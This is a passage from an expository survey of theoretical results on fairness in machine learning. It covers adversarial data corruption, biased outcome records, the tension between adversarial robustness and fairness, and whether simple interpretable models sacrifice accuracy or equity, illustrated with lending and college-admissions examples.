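
The adversary can also cause unfairness that does not show up in the error rate. Konstantinov and Lampert change the example so that all applicants of types 3 and 4 repay, and the two populations differ only in which type belongs to which group. Each model now wrongly refuses one of these types, so both have an error of about 0.5% in either population. Yet the wrong model's gap in approval rates is still 10.6 points wider. They point out that inaccurate models are often easy to detect, whereas a biased but accurate one could go unnoticed for a long time, especially if the bank doesn't record applicants' groups when it makes decisions. They prove a similar result for equal opportunity, though that bound shrinks to zero if both groups contain the same number of repayers, which they suspect is a weakness of the proof.

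These results all depend on specially built hypothesis classes. Suppose the bank had a third model that approved types 1, 3 and 4. In the first example, its gap would be only 0.5 points wider than the right model's in either population, and its error 0.5 points higher. In the second example, it would make no mistakes. The theorems therefore prove that no learning method can protect fairness in every hypothesis class, but not that a bank using linear classifiers or neural networks would suffer the same damage.

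Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that, given enough data, certain learning methods keep the extra gap in approval rates below a constant multiple of α/s, provided that some model in the class is best for both accuracy and fairness. But the constant is so large that, for a group of 5%, the bound is below 100 percentage points only if the adversary controls less than about 0.24% of the records.

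A small set of verified records may be more useful. In the first example, a single genuine record of type 3 or 4 is enough to identify the population, and a random sample of 500 verified records has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one. The conflict is therefore unavoidable only with the existing data, which is why Konstantinov and Lampert recommend strict data collection.

### Randomized classifiers

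Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. They let the bank randomize any model in its class by ignoring the model for a chosen fraction of each group and approving those applicants with a fixed probability. The bank can then adjust each group's approval rate gradually, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert's bank could change it only by switching models.

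Blum and colleagues then ask how much accuracy a bank can lose compared with the best fair model it could have chosen with clean data. This loss depends heavily on the definition of fairness.

| Requirement | Worst-case loss of accuracy | Example with 1% of records corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Of order α | At most about 2 points |
| Equal opportunity | Of order √α | 5 points in a hard case |
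| Equalized odds | Constant | 50% error in the larger group in a hard case |

Requiring demographic parity sacrifices little accuracy because the adversary can greatly distort approval rates only in a small group. In a group that makes up 5% of applicants, corrupting 1% of all records can shift the apparent approval rate by up to 16.8 points. Correcting this changes the decision for at most 16.8% of the group, or 0.84% of all applicants. Even without a fairness requirement, a bank can lose accuracy of order α to the same adversary, where α is the fraction of records corrupted.

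Equal opportunity reduces accuracy more because the bank cannot tell which recorded repayers are real. Suppose Group 0 makes up 10% of applicants, half of each group would repay, and a perfect classifier exists. The adversary inserts Group 0 applicants who have the features of defaulters but are recorded as having repaid. These make up 16.8% of the group's recorded repayers, so the perfect classifier seems to approve only 83.2% of repayers in Group 0, compared with 100% in Group 1. To equalize the recorded rates, the bank can either approve all of Group 0's defaulters, who are 5% of all applicants, or refuse 16.8% of Group 1's repayers, who are 7.6% of all applicants. Approving the defaulters reduces accuracy less, but still by 5 percentage points, even though the original classifier was perfectly accurate and fair.

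Under equalized odds, corrupting the data for a tiny group can make predictions for everyone else no better than chance. Suppose Group 0 makes up 1% of applicants, and the adversary adds a copy of each of its records with the opposite outcome. Any classifier then approves the same share of recorded repayers and recorded defaulters in that group. Equalized odds requires the same approval rates in Group 1, so the bank must approve repayers and defaulters equally often there too. If half of Group 1 would repay, the error is 50%. The same attack works if the bank wants approvals to be equally reliable in both groups. If the bank instead requires calibrated scores, the loss of accuracy is only of order α, because the bank can recalibrate each group separately.

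These results don't overturn the earlier bound on unfairness, because Blum and colleagues measure accuracy on clean data but require fairness only on the corrupted records. They guarantee nothing about the gap in approval rates among real applicants. Suppose the best fair model approves half of each group, and Group 0 makes up 5% of applicants. The adversary uses 1% of the records to insert Group 0 applicants whom the model approves, which raises the group's apparent approval rate to 58.4%. The randomized classifier in the proof restores apparent equality by refusing 14.4% of the Group 0 applicants it would have approved. Among real applicants, it approves 42.8% of Group 0 and 50% of Group 1. This creates a gap of 7.2 points but changes fewer than 0.4% of all decisions, so accuracy hardly suffers.

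Blum and colleagues also assume that at least one model in the original class is fair on clean data. This holds in Konstantinov and Lampert's example for equal opportunity, but not in their example for demographic parity. The earlier paper's bound on extra error is only of order α, not the constant loss of accuracy that Blum and colleagues describe. The extra unfairness, however, can become constant when the corrupted share is comparable to the size of the smaller group.

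### When fairness corrects the data

Real bias in records may follow a simpler pattern than corruption by an adversary. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study two kinds of bias that affect only the disadvantaged group. Some of its repayers, chosen at random, are either missing from the data or listed as defaulters. Blum and Stangl prove that a bank can then improve its accuracy by requiring equal opportunity, even if it doesn't care about fairness.

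Suppose a bank has 720 applicants from Group 1 and 180 from Group 0. Half of each group have good credit histories. Two-thirds of applicants with good histories repay, compared with one-third of those with bad histories. The most accurate rule approves only applicants with good histories and is wrong about a third of each group. But the bank has lost two-thirds of the records of Group 0's repayers. Among Group 0 applicants with good histories, 60 repaid and 30 defaulted, but the surviving records show only 20 repaying and 30 defaulting. A method that minimizes errors on these records therefore refuses everyone in Group 0.

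| Rule | Mistakes in the biased records | Real mistakes | Repayers approved in Group 1 | Repayers approved in Group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve good histories in both groups | 280 | 300 | 67% | 67% |
| Approve good histories in Group 1, refuse all of Group 0 | 270 | 330 | 67% | 0% |
| Refuse everyone | 390 | 450 | 0% | 0% |

Equal opportunity rules out the second row. To keep refusing all of Group 0, the bank would also have to refuse all the repayers in Group 1, which would add far more mistakes than it prevented. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records, because random losses don't change the share of repayers who have good histories. Requiring equal opportunity therefore cuts real mistakes from 330 to 300, and the bank doesn't need to know how biased its records are.

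Other fairness definitions work less well because the best rule can look unfair on biased records. In the example, 50 of the 120 surviving records from Group 0 show good histories, so the best rule seems to approve 42% of that group and 50% of Group 1, which violates demographic parity. The best rule still satisfies equalized odds when repayers are missing from the records, but not when outcomes are recorded wrongly. If the bank had instead recorded a third of Group 0's repayers as defaulters, the best rule would seem to approve 42% of defaulters in Group 0 and 33% in Group 1.

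Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. When the only problem is missing repayers, the condition that matters is

(1 − s)(1 − 2e) + s[(1 − e)β − e] > 0

where s is the disadvantaged group's share of applicants, e is the best rule's error and β is the share of the group's repayers whose records survive. The first term reflects what the bank would lose in the other group by abandoning the best rule there. The second reflects how well the best rule seems to do in the disadvantaged group, and it is negative when the bias is severe. With an error of one-third, equal opportunity recovers the best rule even if nearly all the group's repayers are missing, as long as the group makes up less than half of applicants. With an error of 45%, the group must make up less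 than about 18%. A small group is easier to correct for here because the larger group's accurate records outweigh its biased ones, whereas under malicious noise a small group is the easiest target.

Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to populations where some outcomes are less predictable than others, and to any population and hypothesis class where the best model is fair and remains the best after small changes to the data. However, if the same bias acts on the data repeatedly, recovery may eventually become impossible.

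The main limitation is that the best rule must already be fair. Blum and Stangl assume that both groups repay at the same rate and are equally predictable, which removes any real conflict between accuracy and equal opportunity. They acknowledge this may be unrealistic in some settings, but cite evidence that some groups commit certain offences at similar rates and are arrested for them at very different rates. The bias must also be random within the group. If loan officers had mainly misrecorded repayers with good credit histories, the best rule would no longer seem to approve the same share of repayers in both groups.

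### Testing on biased outcomes

A bank that tested the rules in the table against its biased records would conclude that fairness adds ten mistakes, when it actually prevents thirty. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue that many reported trade-offs between fairness and accuracy arise in this way. Researchers often blame unfair models on biased outcomes, then measure accuracy against outcomes with the same bias.

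Since unbiased outcomes are rarely available, Wick and colleagues simulated them. In one experiment, they generated a version of the COMPAS data with two sets of outcomes, one biased and one not, and trained classifiers that enforced demographic parity to different degrees. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when tested on the biased outcomes but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones.

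The simulation assumes that true outcomes are unrelated to group membership. Wick and colleagues argue that this assumption makes the result possible but does not guarantee it, since a classifier that decides at random is also fair. They accept that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy if the groups do differ. The experiment therefore shows that biased test data can create a false trade-off, but it does not measure how many published trade-offs are false.

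*ABCFair* (2024) uses a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased outcomes. Among models trained on the biased outcomes, fairer ones were less accurate when tested on biased outcomes but more accurate when tested on unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy in the usual test, on biased outcomes, did worse on the unbiased ones, so that test would have misled a developer about which method was best.

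*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that if accuracy measurements contain past unfairness, the supposed trade-off is between fairness and unfairness, which is a tautology. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, prove that one can always find an ideal population in which the fairest classifier is also the most accurate. But this does not show that a bank's loan applicants resemble that population. Some groups may really repay at different rates, for instance because of unequal incomes, and correcting the records would not remove that difference.

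The remedy also depends on the kind of bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines the experiments by Wick and colleagues and finds that errors in the recorded outcomes don't change the measured gap in approval rates, because approval rates don't depend on outcomes. If the bias affects which people are in the data, the measured gap can be wrong however large the dataset is. Wick and colleagues deal with this by measuring the gap on a larger set of people whose outcomes are unknown. For example, a bank could use all its past applications, including those it refused, as long as these are not skewed in the same way.

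*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) builds on the experiments by Wick and colleagues, using a causal model to adjust the data before training. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites earlier projects that improved both fairness and accuracy by accounting for bias in existing data.

### Errors in recorded group membership

Records can also assign people to the wrong group. If these errors are random, they make a classifier look fairer than it is. Suppose Group 0 makes up 5% of applicants, and the bank has mistakenly recorded 10% of each group as belonging to the other. Only 32% of the people recorded as Group 0 then belong to it, and a real gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates appears to be about 6 points. If the groups were equal in size, it would appear to be 16 points.

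A bank that knows how often these errors occur can reverse the calculation. Konstantinov and Lampert cite several algorithms that recover a fair model when only the group labels are wrong. Correction is harder if the errors are not random, for instance when the bank guesses applicants' groups from their surnames. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) allow an adversary to choose which group labels to change, but Blum and colleagues note that this analysis assumes a minimum group size.

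## Proofs about fairness and resistance to altered inputs

An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still alter individual applications after the bank has trained its classifier. Defending against these alterations can conflict with fairness even if every training record is correct. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, proved that making a classifier robust can widen the gap in error between two classes. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved that closing this gap can make the classifier less robust. Both proofs use nearly the same model, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

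### Two classes and one threshold

Suppose the bank gives each applicant a score and approves everyone above a threshold. Half the applicants would default. They are the compact class, and their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The other half would repay. They are the spread-out class, and their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. An attacker can move any score by up to 0.5 in either direction.

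The most accurate threshold is −0.34, where the two curves cross, rather than 0, halfway between the means. Just below 0 there are more repayers than defaulters, because the repayers' curve is wider, so lowering the threshold corrects more mistakes than it causes until it reaches −0.34.

For the two classes to have equal error rates, the threshold must be the same number of standard deviations from both means. At −0.34, it is 1.66 standard deviations from the defaulters' mean but 1.17 from the repayers' mean. The bank has to move the threshold towards the defaulters, the more compact class, to −0.67, where both distances are 1.33.

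Robustness requires moving the threshold in the other direction. The worst alteration raises a defaulter's score by 0.5 or lowers a repayer's by 0.5, so the robust error equals the clean error in a population with means of −1.5 and 1.5. A shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for defaulters but only a quarter for repayers, so it increases the density of defaulters near the threshold more than that of repayers. The shifted curves cross at −0.08, which is the threshold that minimizes robust error.

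| Goal | Threshold | Defaulters approved | Repayers refused | Gap (points) | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest clean error | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 7.3 | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Equal clean errors | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Lowest robust error | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 12.1 | 8.8% | 14.6% |

Closing the gap raises robust error modestly, by 2.0 percentage points compared with the most accurate threshold and 2.5 compared with the most robust one. Improving robustness looks like a worse trade-off, because moving from the most accurate threshold to the most robust one widens the gap by 4.9 points and lowers robust error by only 0.5.

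Tran and colleagues prove that the thresholds always come in this order if the alterations and the difference in spread are not too large. They conclude that a classifier cannot be both fair and robust in this task. More precisely, no threshold both equalizes the errors and minimizes the robust error. A bank can still compromise with a threshold of −0.5, which cuts the gap to 3.9 points and gives a robust error of 15.9%.

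At a threshold of −0.5, the two classes also have equal robust errors. At −0.67, where their clean errors are equal, an attacker can get 20.2% of defaulters approved but only 13.9% of repayers refused. Xu and colleagues want both kinds of equality, but in this model no threshold achieves both. Some later work tries to help the worst-off class instead of making the classes equal. For example, *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) derives a bound on that class's robust error.

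The distance between the classes matters as well as their spread. *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gap shrinks steadily as the classes move apart, with or without an attack. If the means were −3 and 3, equal clean errors would add only 0.9 points to the lowest possible robust error, though that is still an increase of about a fifth. Distance may also be a more realistic explanation than spread. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Lee and colleagues found that a robust model's accuracy on a category depended on its distance from the others, with no apparent link to its spread.

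### Distance to the threshold

Tran and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of applicants whom the classifier gets right but whose decision an attacker could reverse. It is 6.6% at the most accurate threshold, 8.0% at the equal-error threshold and 5.8% at the most robust one. About two-thirds of the robust error added by equalizing the classes' error rates is therefore boundary error, and the rest is clean error.

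They attribute the rise in boundary error to applicants being closer to the threshold. Of all thresholds between the two means, the one with equal error rates has the smallest average distance to applicants' scores, because it is the median score, and the median of a set of numbers is the point with the smallest average distance to them. It is the median because, when the classes are equal in size and have equal error rates, as many defaulters are wrongly approved as repayers are wrongly refused, so half of all applicants are above the threshold. This holds whatever the shape of the curves.

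The average distance hardly changes in the example, at 2.14 for the most accurate threshold, 2.13 for the equal-error one and 2.16 for the most robust one, while boundary error varies by more than a third. Boundary error depends more on the number of correctly classified applicants within 0.5 of the threshold. Lowering the threshold from −0.34 to −0.67 raises the share of defaulters in that position from 7.5% to 11.1%. A developer who monitored only the average distance could miss most of the change in boundary error.

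### Output classes and groups of people

Both proofs concern the gap between classes, not between groups of people. Tran and colleagues say that, to simplify the explanation, they treat the protected attribute as identical to the classifier's output.

The class-wise gap can still cause a gap between groups if they repay at different rates. Suppose repayers have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do defaulters. Then

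gap in error between groups = difference in repayment rates × class-wise gap

If 65% of one group and 35% of an equally large group would repay, the groups' error rates differ by 2.2 points at the most accurate threshold and 3.6 points at the most robust one. Accuracy parity therefore conflicts with robustness, but the error gap between groups is less than a third of the gap between classes. Equal opportunity doesn't conflict with robustness, because any threshold approves the same share of repayers in both groups. Demographic parity compares approval rates, which differ by about 25 points at all three thresholds.

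Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, found a similar pattern for demographic parity when they predicted high incomes from American census data. On unaltered data, adversarial training hardly changed the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions, which went from 19.0 to 18.5 percentage points for logistic regression and from 18.6 to 18.3 for a small neural network. But the strongest attack widened the gap by about 5 points in ordinary models and by less than 1 point in adversarially trained ones.

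They also prove that demographic parity places no limit on the gap in true positive rates, even if the groups have the same base rate. In their experiment, averaged over three runs, the adversarially trained neural network's true positive rate was 8.7 points higher for men than for women, but 8.7 points higher for women after they added a limit on the parity gap to the training.

### Linear models

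Xu and colleagues allow any number of features but only linear classifiers. In their model every feature is equally informative, so the best linear classifier weights them equally and applies a threshold to their sum. Suppose the bank records 100 independent features. Each has a mean of −0.2 for defaulters and 0.2 for repayers, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.05. Ten times the average of these features has the same distribution as the score in the earlier example, so the best linear classifiers have the same errors as in the table.

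A curved boundary avoids nearly all of these errors. Repayers' records are much more scattered than defaulters', so the bank can approve anyone whose record is more than 13.5 units from the average defaulter's. This rule misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 applicants of either class, even under attack. With many features, the conflict is therefore unavoidable only for linear classifiers. Nonlinear classifiers can't avoid it when there is only one feature, because adding a second threshold would gain almost nothing.

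### Unequal class sizes and heavy tails

Classes can also differ in size. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The classes can have any means, and their features can be related in any way, but the spread and these relationships must be the same in both classes. The paper finds that robustness has two effects on the best linear classifier.

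First, making a classifier robust changes how much weight each feature gets, because an attacker can overwhelm the weaker ones. This generally raises the error of both classes, and by the same amount if they are equal in size. Second, the classifier favours the larger class more. An alteration that brings the classes closer together makes each applicant's features less informative, so the classifier relies more on which outcome is more common. Hu and colleagues prove that when one class is larger, the gap between the two classes' error on unaltered inputs is always wider for the most robust linear classifier than for the most accurate one.

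The result depends on the distributions being bell curves. Hu and colleagues also study heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are much more common. The table compares bell curves with one of these, the Cauchy distribution. There are four repayers for every defaulter, both classes have the same spread, the curves are centred on 2 and −2, and alterations are again at most 0.5.

| Shape of scores | Classifier | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Gap (points) |
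|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Most accurate | 0.9% | 4.9% | 4.0 |
| Bell curve | Most robust | 0.7% | 6.2% | 5.5 |
| Cauchy | Most accurate | 10.7% | 22.9% | 12.2 |
| Cauchy | Most robust | 11.0% | 21.7% | 10.7 |

With Cauchy scores, robustness narrows the gap. The curves are so flat far from their centres that a score halfway between the classes carries little information about repayment. Moving the classes closer together makes such scores more informative, so class size matters less. Hu and colleagues prove that the gap narrows whenever the centres are far enough apart for the imbalance. If the imbalance is extreme, robustness makes no difference. In this example, both classifiers approve everyone once repayers outnumber defaulters by 66 to one.

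The conflict can be much larger than in the examples so far. Hu and colleagues describe a case with four strong features and 48 weak ones, in which one class is about seven times as large as the other. On unaltered inputs, the most accurate linear classifier misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class, while the most robust one misclassifies half of the smaller class. Its robust error is 11.7%, and any linear classifier with equal clean error rates for the two classes has a robust error of at least 30.9%. But the attack here is so strong that robustness has little value, since always predicting the larger class has a robust error of only 11.9%.

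These theorems cover two classes of the same shape, so they don't address classes that differ in both size and spread. Hu and colleagues leave protected groups to future work. They also report critical flaws in another proof that robustness and fairness conflict, by Ma, Wang and Liu (2022).

### When the goals agree

Hu and colleagues identify cases in which a classifier can be as robust as possible without losing accuracy, and both classes then have the same error. This happens when two bell-shaped classes have the same size and shape and the attacker is limited by the straight-line distance between the original and altered records. For such classes, the same is true for other kinds of alteration if the features are independent and equally noisy and the class means differ by the same amount in every feature.

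Fairness and robustness are also compatible if the classes are far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that if any two cases from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier makes no mistakes even when an attacker can move each case by up to r. The classifier assigns each case to the nearest class, and a case moved by up to r is still at least as close to its own class as to any other. Because the classifier makes no mistakes, it satisfies accuracy parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds for every group of people, with or without an attack. It still violates demographic parity if the groups have different base rates.

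Yang and colleagues found that the classes in four image datasets were far enough apart for the attacks researchers usually test, except for a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differed by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.031. Yang and colleagues caution that images not in the datasets might be closer together. Loan data is unlikely to meet the condition, since two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes.

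Even if a perfectly robust classifier exists, the bank may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any number of records, there are populations where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn one that is both accurate and robust from that many records. This is a worst-case result, like Than's theorem about small samples, so it does not show how often real data have this problem.

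Other theorems link robustness to demographic parity through smoothness, which limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019) proves that

gap in average output between groups ≤ K × W

where K is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input, and W is the average distance one would have to move one group's records to make their distribution match the other's. Suppose the bank approves applicants at random with a probability that changes by at most 0.1 per unit, and W is 0.5. Approval rates then differ by at most 5 percentage points. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) attributes a similar bound for randomized decisions to a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues. Neither bound covers a fixed threshold, where a tiny difference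 in score can change the decision completely. They also allow large gaps when the groups' records differ a lot.

Robustness is closely related to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020) shows that randomized smoothing, which defends against altered inputs by adding random noise to them, can make any model individually fair. The guarantee depends on how similarity is measured, and a bank using such a model can still have very different approval rates for two groups with different records.

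Robustness to altered inputs can help or harm small groups whose records do not follow the usual pattern. Suppose living in a certain district is correlated with repayment for 95% of past borrowers but does not affect it. A model that relies on the district will often be wrong about the other 5%. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that, for linear regression on normally distributed data, adversarial training increases reliance on such misleading features when the attacker's total change across all features is limited. If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to a fixed amount, reliance increases only when the misleading feature has a larger scale than the genuine one.

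In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) find that attacks of the second kind can be beneficial. Training on altered data raised average accuracy across equally weighted subgroups when the misleading pattern was moderately common. When the pattern was very common, accuracy rose if the genuine feature separated the classes more clearly than the misleading one, and fell if the misleading feature separated them more clearly. The theory simplifies adversarial training to a single round of alterations, but experiments that altered the data at every step gave matching results. Those experiments used artificial data with two features, because it is hard to measure how clearly each feature separates the classes in real data.

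## Proofs about simple, interpretable models

Developers usually make a model readable by simplifying it, most often by using fewer variables. This restricts the hypothesis class, which can limit how accurate the model can be. Many people accept lower accuracy because they expect a short, checkable rule to be fairer. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that, under certain conditions, for every simple rule there is a more complicated one that is both more accurate and more equitable.

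### A college that drops the essay

One of their examples is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half of them from a disadvantaged group, and the college wants to admit those most likely to graduate.

| Grades | Essay | Chance of graduating | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | 90% | 200 | 40 |
| High | Weak | 60% | 100 | 60 |
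| Low | Strong | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Low | Weak | 20% | 100 | 300 |

The theorem has three main premises. First, true merit must not depend on group, so applicants with the same grades and essay have the same chance of graduating. Second, the disadvantaged group must have fewer high-merit profiles, meaning that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with each step up in merit. Here it rises from 1:3 in the bottom row to 5:1 in the top row. Third, a simple rule pools applicants whom the full records would distinguish and gives them the pool's average. Without essays, the college has a pool of 400 applicants with high grades, 78% of whom would graduate, and a pool of 600 with low grades, 30% of whom would.

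Kleinberg and Mullainathan measure accuracy by the average merit of the people admitted, and equity by the share who come from the disadvantaged group. The table compares four ways of filling 160 places.

| Rule | Would graduate | From the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| High grades, chosen at random | 78% | 25% |
| Disadvantaged applicants with high grades and strong essays first, then others with high grades at random | 80% | 37.5% |
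| High grades, advantaged group first | 80% | 0% |
| High grades and strong essays, chosen at random | 90% | 16.7% |

The second rule is better than the first on both measures, and at least as good on both for any number of places. A college that looks only at grades could therefore increase both accuracy and equity, so it is not trading one for the other. In the theorem, simplicity conflicts with both.

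The third rule illustrates their other conclusion, that simplification can turn disadvantage into bias. If the college reads every essay, knowing an applicant's group does not improve its predictions. If it ignores essays, it can expect 80% of advantaged applicants with high grades to graduate, compared with 72% of disadvantaged ones, because fewer of them have strong essays. A college that cares only about graduation then has a reason to favour the advantaged group, and with 160 places it would admit only advantaged applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this incentive arises under any rule that ignores group membership and pools people of different merit. They compare it to the effect of "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. In a field experiment by Agan and Starr, racial gaps in callbacks grew after such policies took effect.

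Group membership can even predict merit better than one of the variables that determine it. Suppose applicants succeed if they have at least two of three skills. Advantaged applicants have a 90% chance of having each skill, and disadvantaged applicants have a 10% chance. A college has places for half the applicants and can record only one variable. If it selects on any one skill, 91% of the students it admits succeed. If it selects on group, 97.2% do.

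### Why every pooled rule can be improved

The proof shows that when a pool contains both groups, moving a few of its best disadvantaged applicants up the ranking, or a few of its worst advantaged applicants down, raises both accuracy and equity.

The hard case is a rule that already uses group membership, so that each pool contains only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such a rule must rank some advantaged applicant above a disadvantaged one with an identical record. For example, under the third rule in the table, an advantaged applicant with high grades and a strong essay scores 80%, while a disadvantaged applicant with the same record scores 72%, although both have a 90% chance of graduating. Moving the disadvantaged applicant to the top improves both measures.

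The proof can work by moving arbitrarily few applicants, so it guarantees that an improvement exists but doesn't give its size. The better rule may also have to treat people with identical records differently, for example by lottery. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where every improvement requires this.

### How much depends on the premises

The premise about merit requires records so complete that knowing a person's group adds no further information. It fails in the earlier lending example where the two groups needed different cut-offs for the same score, because a bank that already used all its records would still have a reason to ask which group an applicant belonged to.

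The premise about disadvantage also requires more than a lower average. In a counterexample by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, average merit is 0.182 in the advantaged group and 0.174 in the disadvantaged group. But the disadvantaged group has the higher average among applicants with high grades, at 0.825 against 0.72, and a slightly higher average among those with low grades. The advantaged group is ahead overall only because more of its members have high grades. In this case, if the college drops the essay, using group membership helps the disadvantaged applicants, and no other rule improves on the result in both accuracy and equity.

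Their measure of equity differs from group fairness because a larger share of disadvantaged applicants among those admitted always counts as better, even if it makes the groups less equal. With 160 places, the second rule in the table cuts the gap in admission rates from 16 to 8 percentage points and the gap in true positive rates from 15.1 to 0.6 points. With 40 places, the same rule admits only disadvantaged applicants, so the gap in admission rates doubles from 4 to 8 points and the gap in true positive rates grows from 3.8 to 19.8 points. The theorem therefore does not prove that simple rules conflict with demographic parity or equal opportunity.

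Defining simplicity as pooling includes short decision trees and rules that drop variables. It excludes linear models in general, because they can give every profile a different score, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave those as an open question. But a tree with thousands of branches counts as simple if even one branch pools people of different merit.

The improved rule may be hard to read, though the one in the college example fits in a sentence. The theorem applies to that rule as well, so the college could improve it again, and each round would add exceptions. Each round would also require the college to know the graduation rate of a smaller set of people. With few records, those estimates would be unreliable, which is one reason learning methods pool people.

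### Counting mistakes instead of places

Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, objects to measuring equity by the share of places that go to disadvantaged applicants, because a perfectly accurate classifier should count as perfectly fair and under that measure it does not. He proposes a weighted count of mistakes instead. Rejecting a qualified disadvantaged applicant or accepting an unqualified advantaged one counts at least as much as making the same mistake about an applicant from the other group.

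If the first kind of mistake counts double and there are 160 places, admission by grades alone scores about 580, where lower is better. Giving priority to disadvantaged applicants with high grades and strong essays scores 550, and using grades and essays for everybody scores 535. By this measure, reading all the essays is fairer than ignoring them, although it looked less equitable in the table.

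Agarwal proves that some more complex classifier improves on every pooled rule in both accuracy and this kind of fairness. The proof does not need the premise about disadvantage, so the result covers many more populations. But the two goals overlap. If all mistakes have equal weight, fairness and accuracy are the same, and the theorem shows only that pooling people of different merit reduces accuracy. Neither this result nor Kleinberg and Mullainathan's covers linear classifiers.

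### When simple models are as accurate as complex ones

These theorems matter little in practice if the improvements are tiny. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of arrests.

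Rudin's best-known example is a three-rule model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't prove that three rules can match the best machine learning. But she reports that standard learning methods do no better on this problem. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the company FICO asked for complex models with explanations, but readable models performed just as well.

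Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors and false assumptions in the data. Correcting them helped much more than changing the algorithm.

Rudin also argues that people can find and debate unfairness more easily in a readable model. Anyone can see that the three rules treat young men differently from young women, and can object to it. COMPAS is a trade secret, so outsiders have had to infer how it works. The length of the COMPAS form causes another kind of unfairness, because a typing error can change a bail decision. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain an error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

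This is compatible with the theorem about pooled rules. The college's grades-only rule is easy to audit, and an auditor would soon notice that it ignores essays. But the disadvantaged applicants who write well would benefit only if the college then changed the rule.

### Many equally accurate models

Rudin argues that simple models succeed because a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and some of them are likely to be readable. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) develops this theory. It defines the Rashomon set as the models whose training error is within a chosen margin of the lowest, and the Rashomon ratio as the share of the hypothesis class that belongs to this set.

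Suppose a class contains 100,000 complex models, and 1% of them are nearly as accurate as the best one. A random sample of 526 models has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one of these. If only 0.1% are that accurate, the sample must contain about 5,200 models for the same chance. Semenova and colleagues treat the simple models as such a sample, but acknowledge that this is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random.

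They also argue, more realistically, that if every complex model has a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model causes only a small change in its error, then some simple model must be nearly as accurate as the best complex one. Whether a particular class of readable models comes that close depends on the problem. In all 52 datasets they examined, moving to larger classes of models at first reduced the best model's training error, then barely changed it.

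*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that, given how people usually train models, noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, meaning that a larger share of the possible models perform almost as well as the best one. The uncertain outcomes that force a lender to choose between accuracy and equal opportunity may therefore also let the lender use a readable model with less loss of accuracy.

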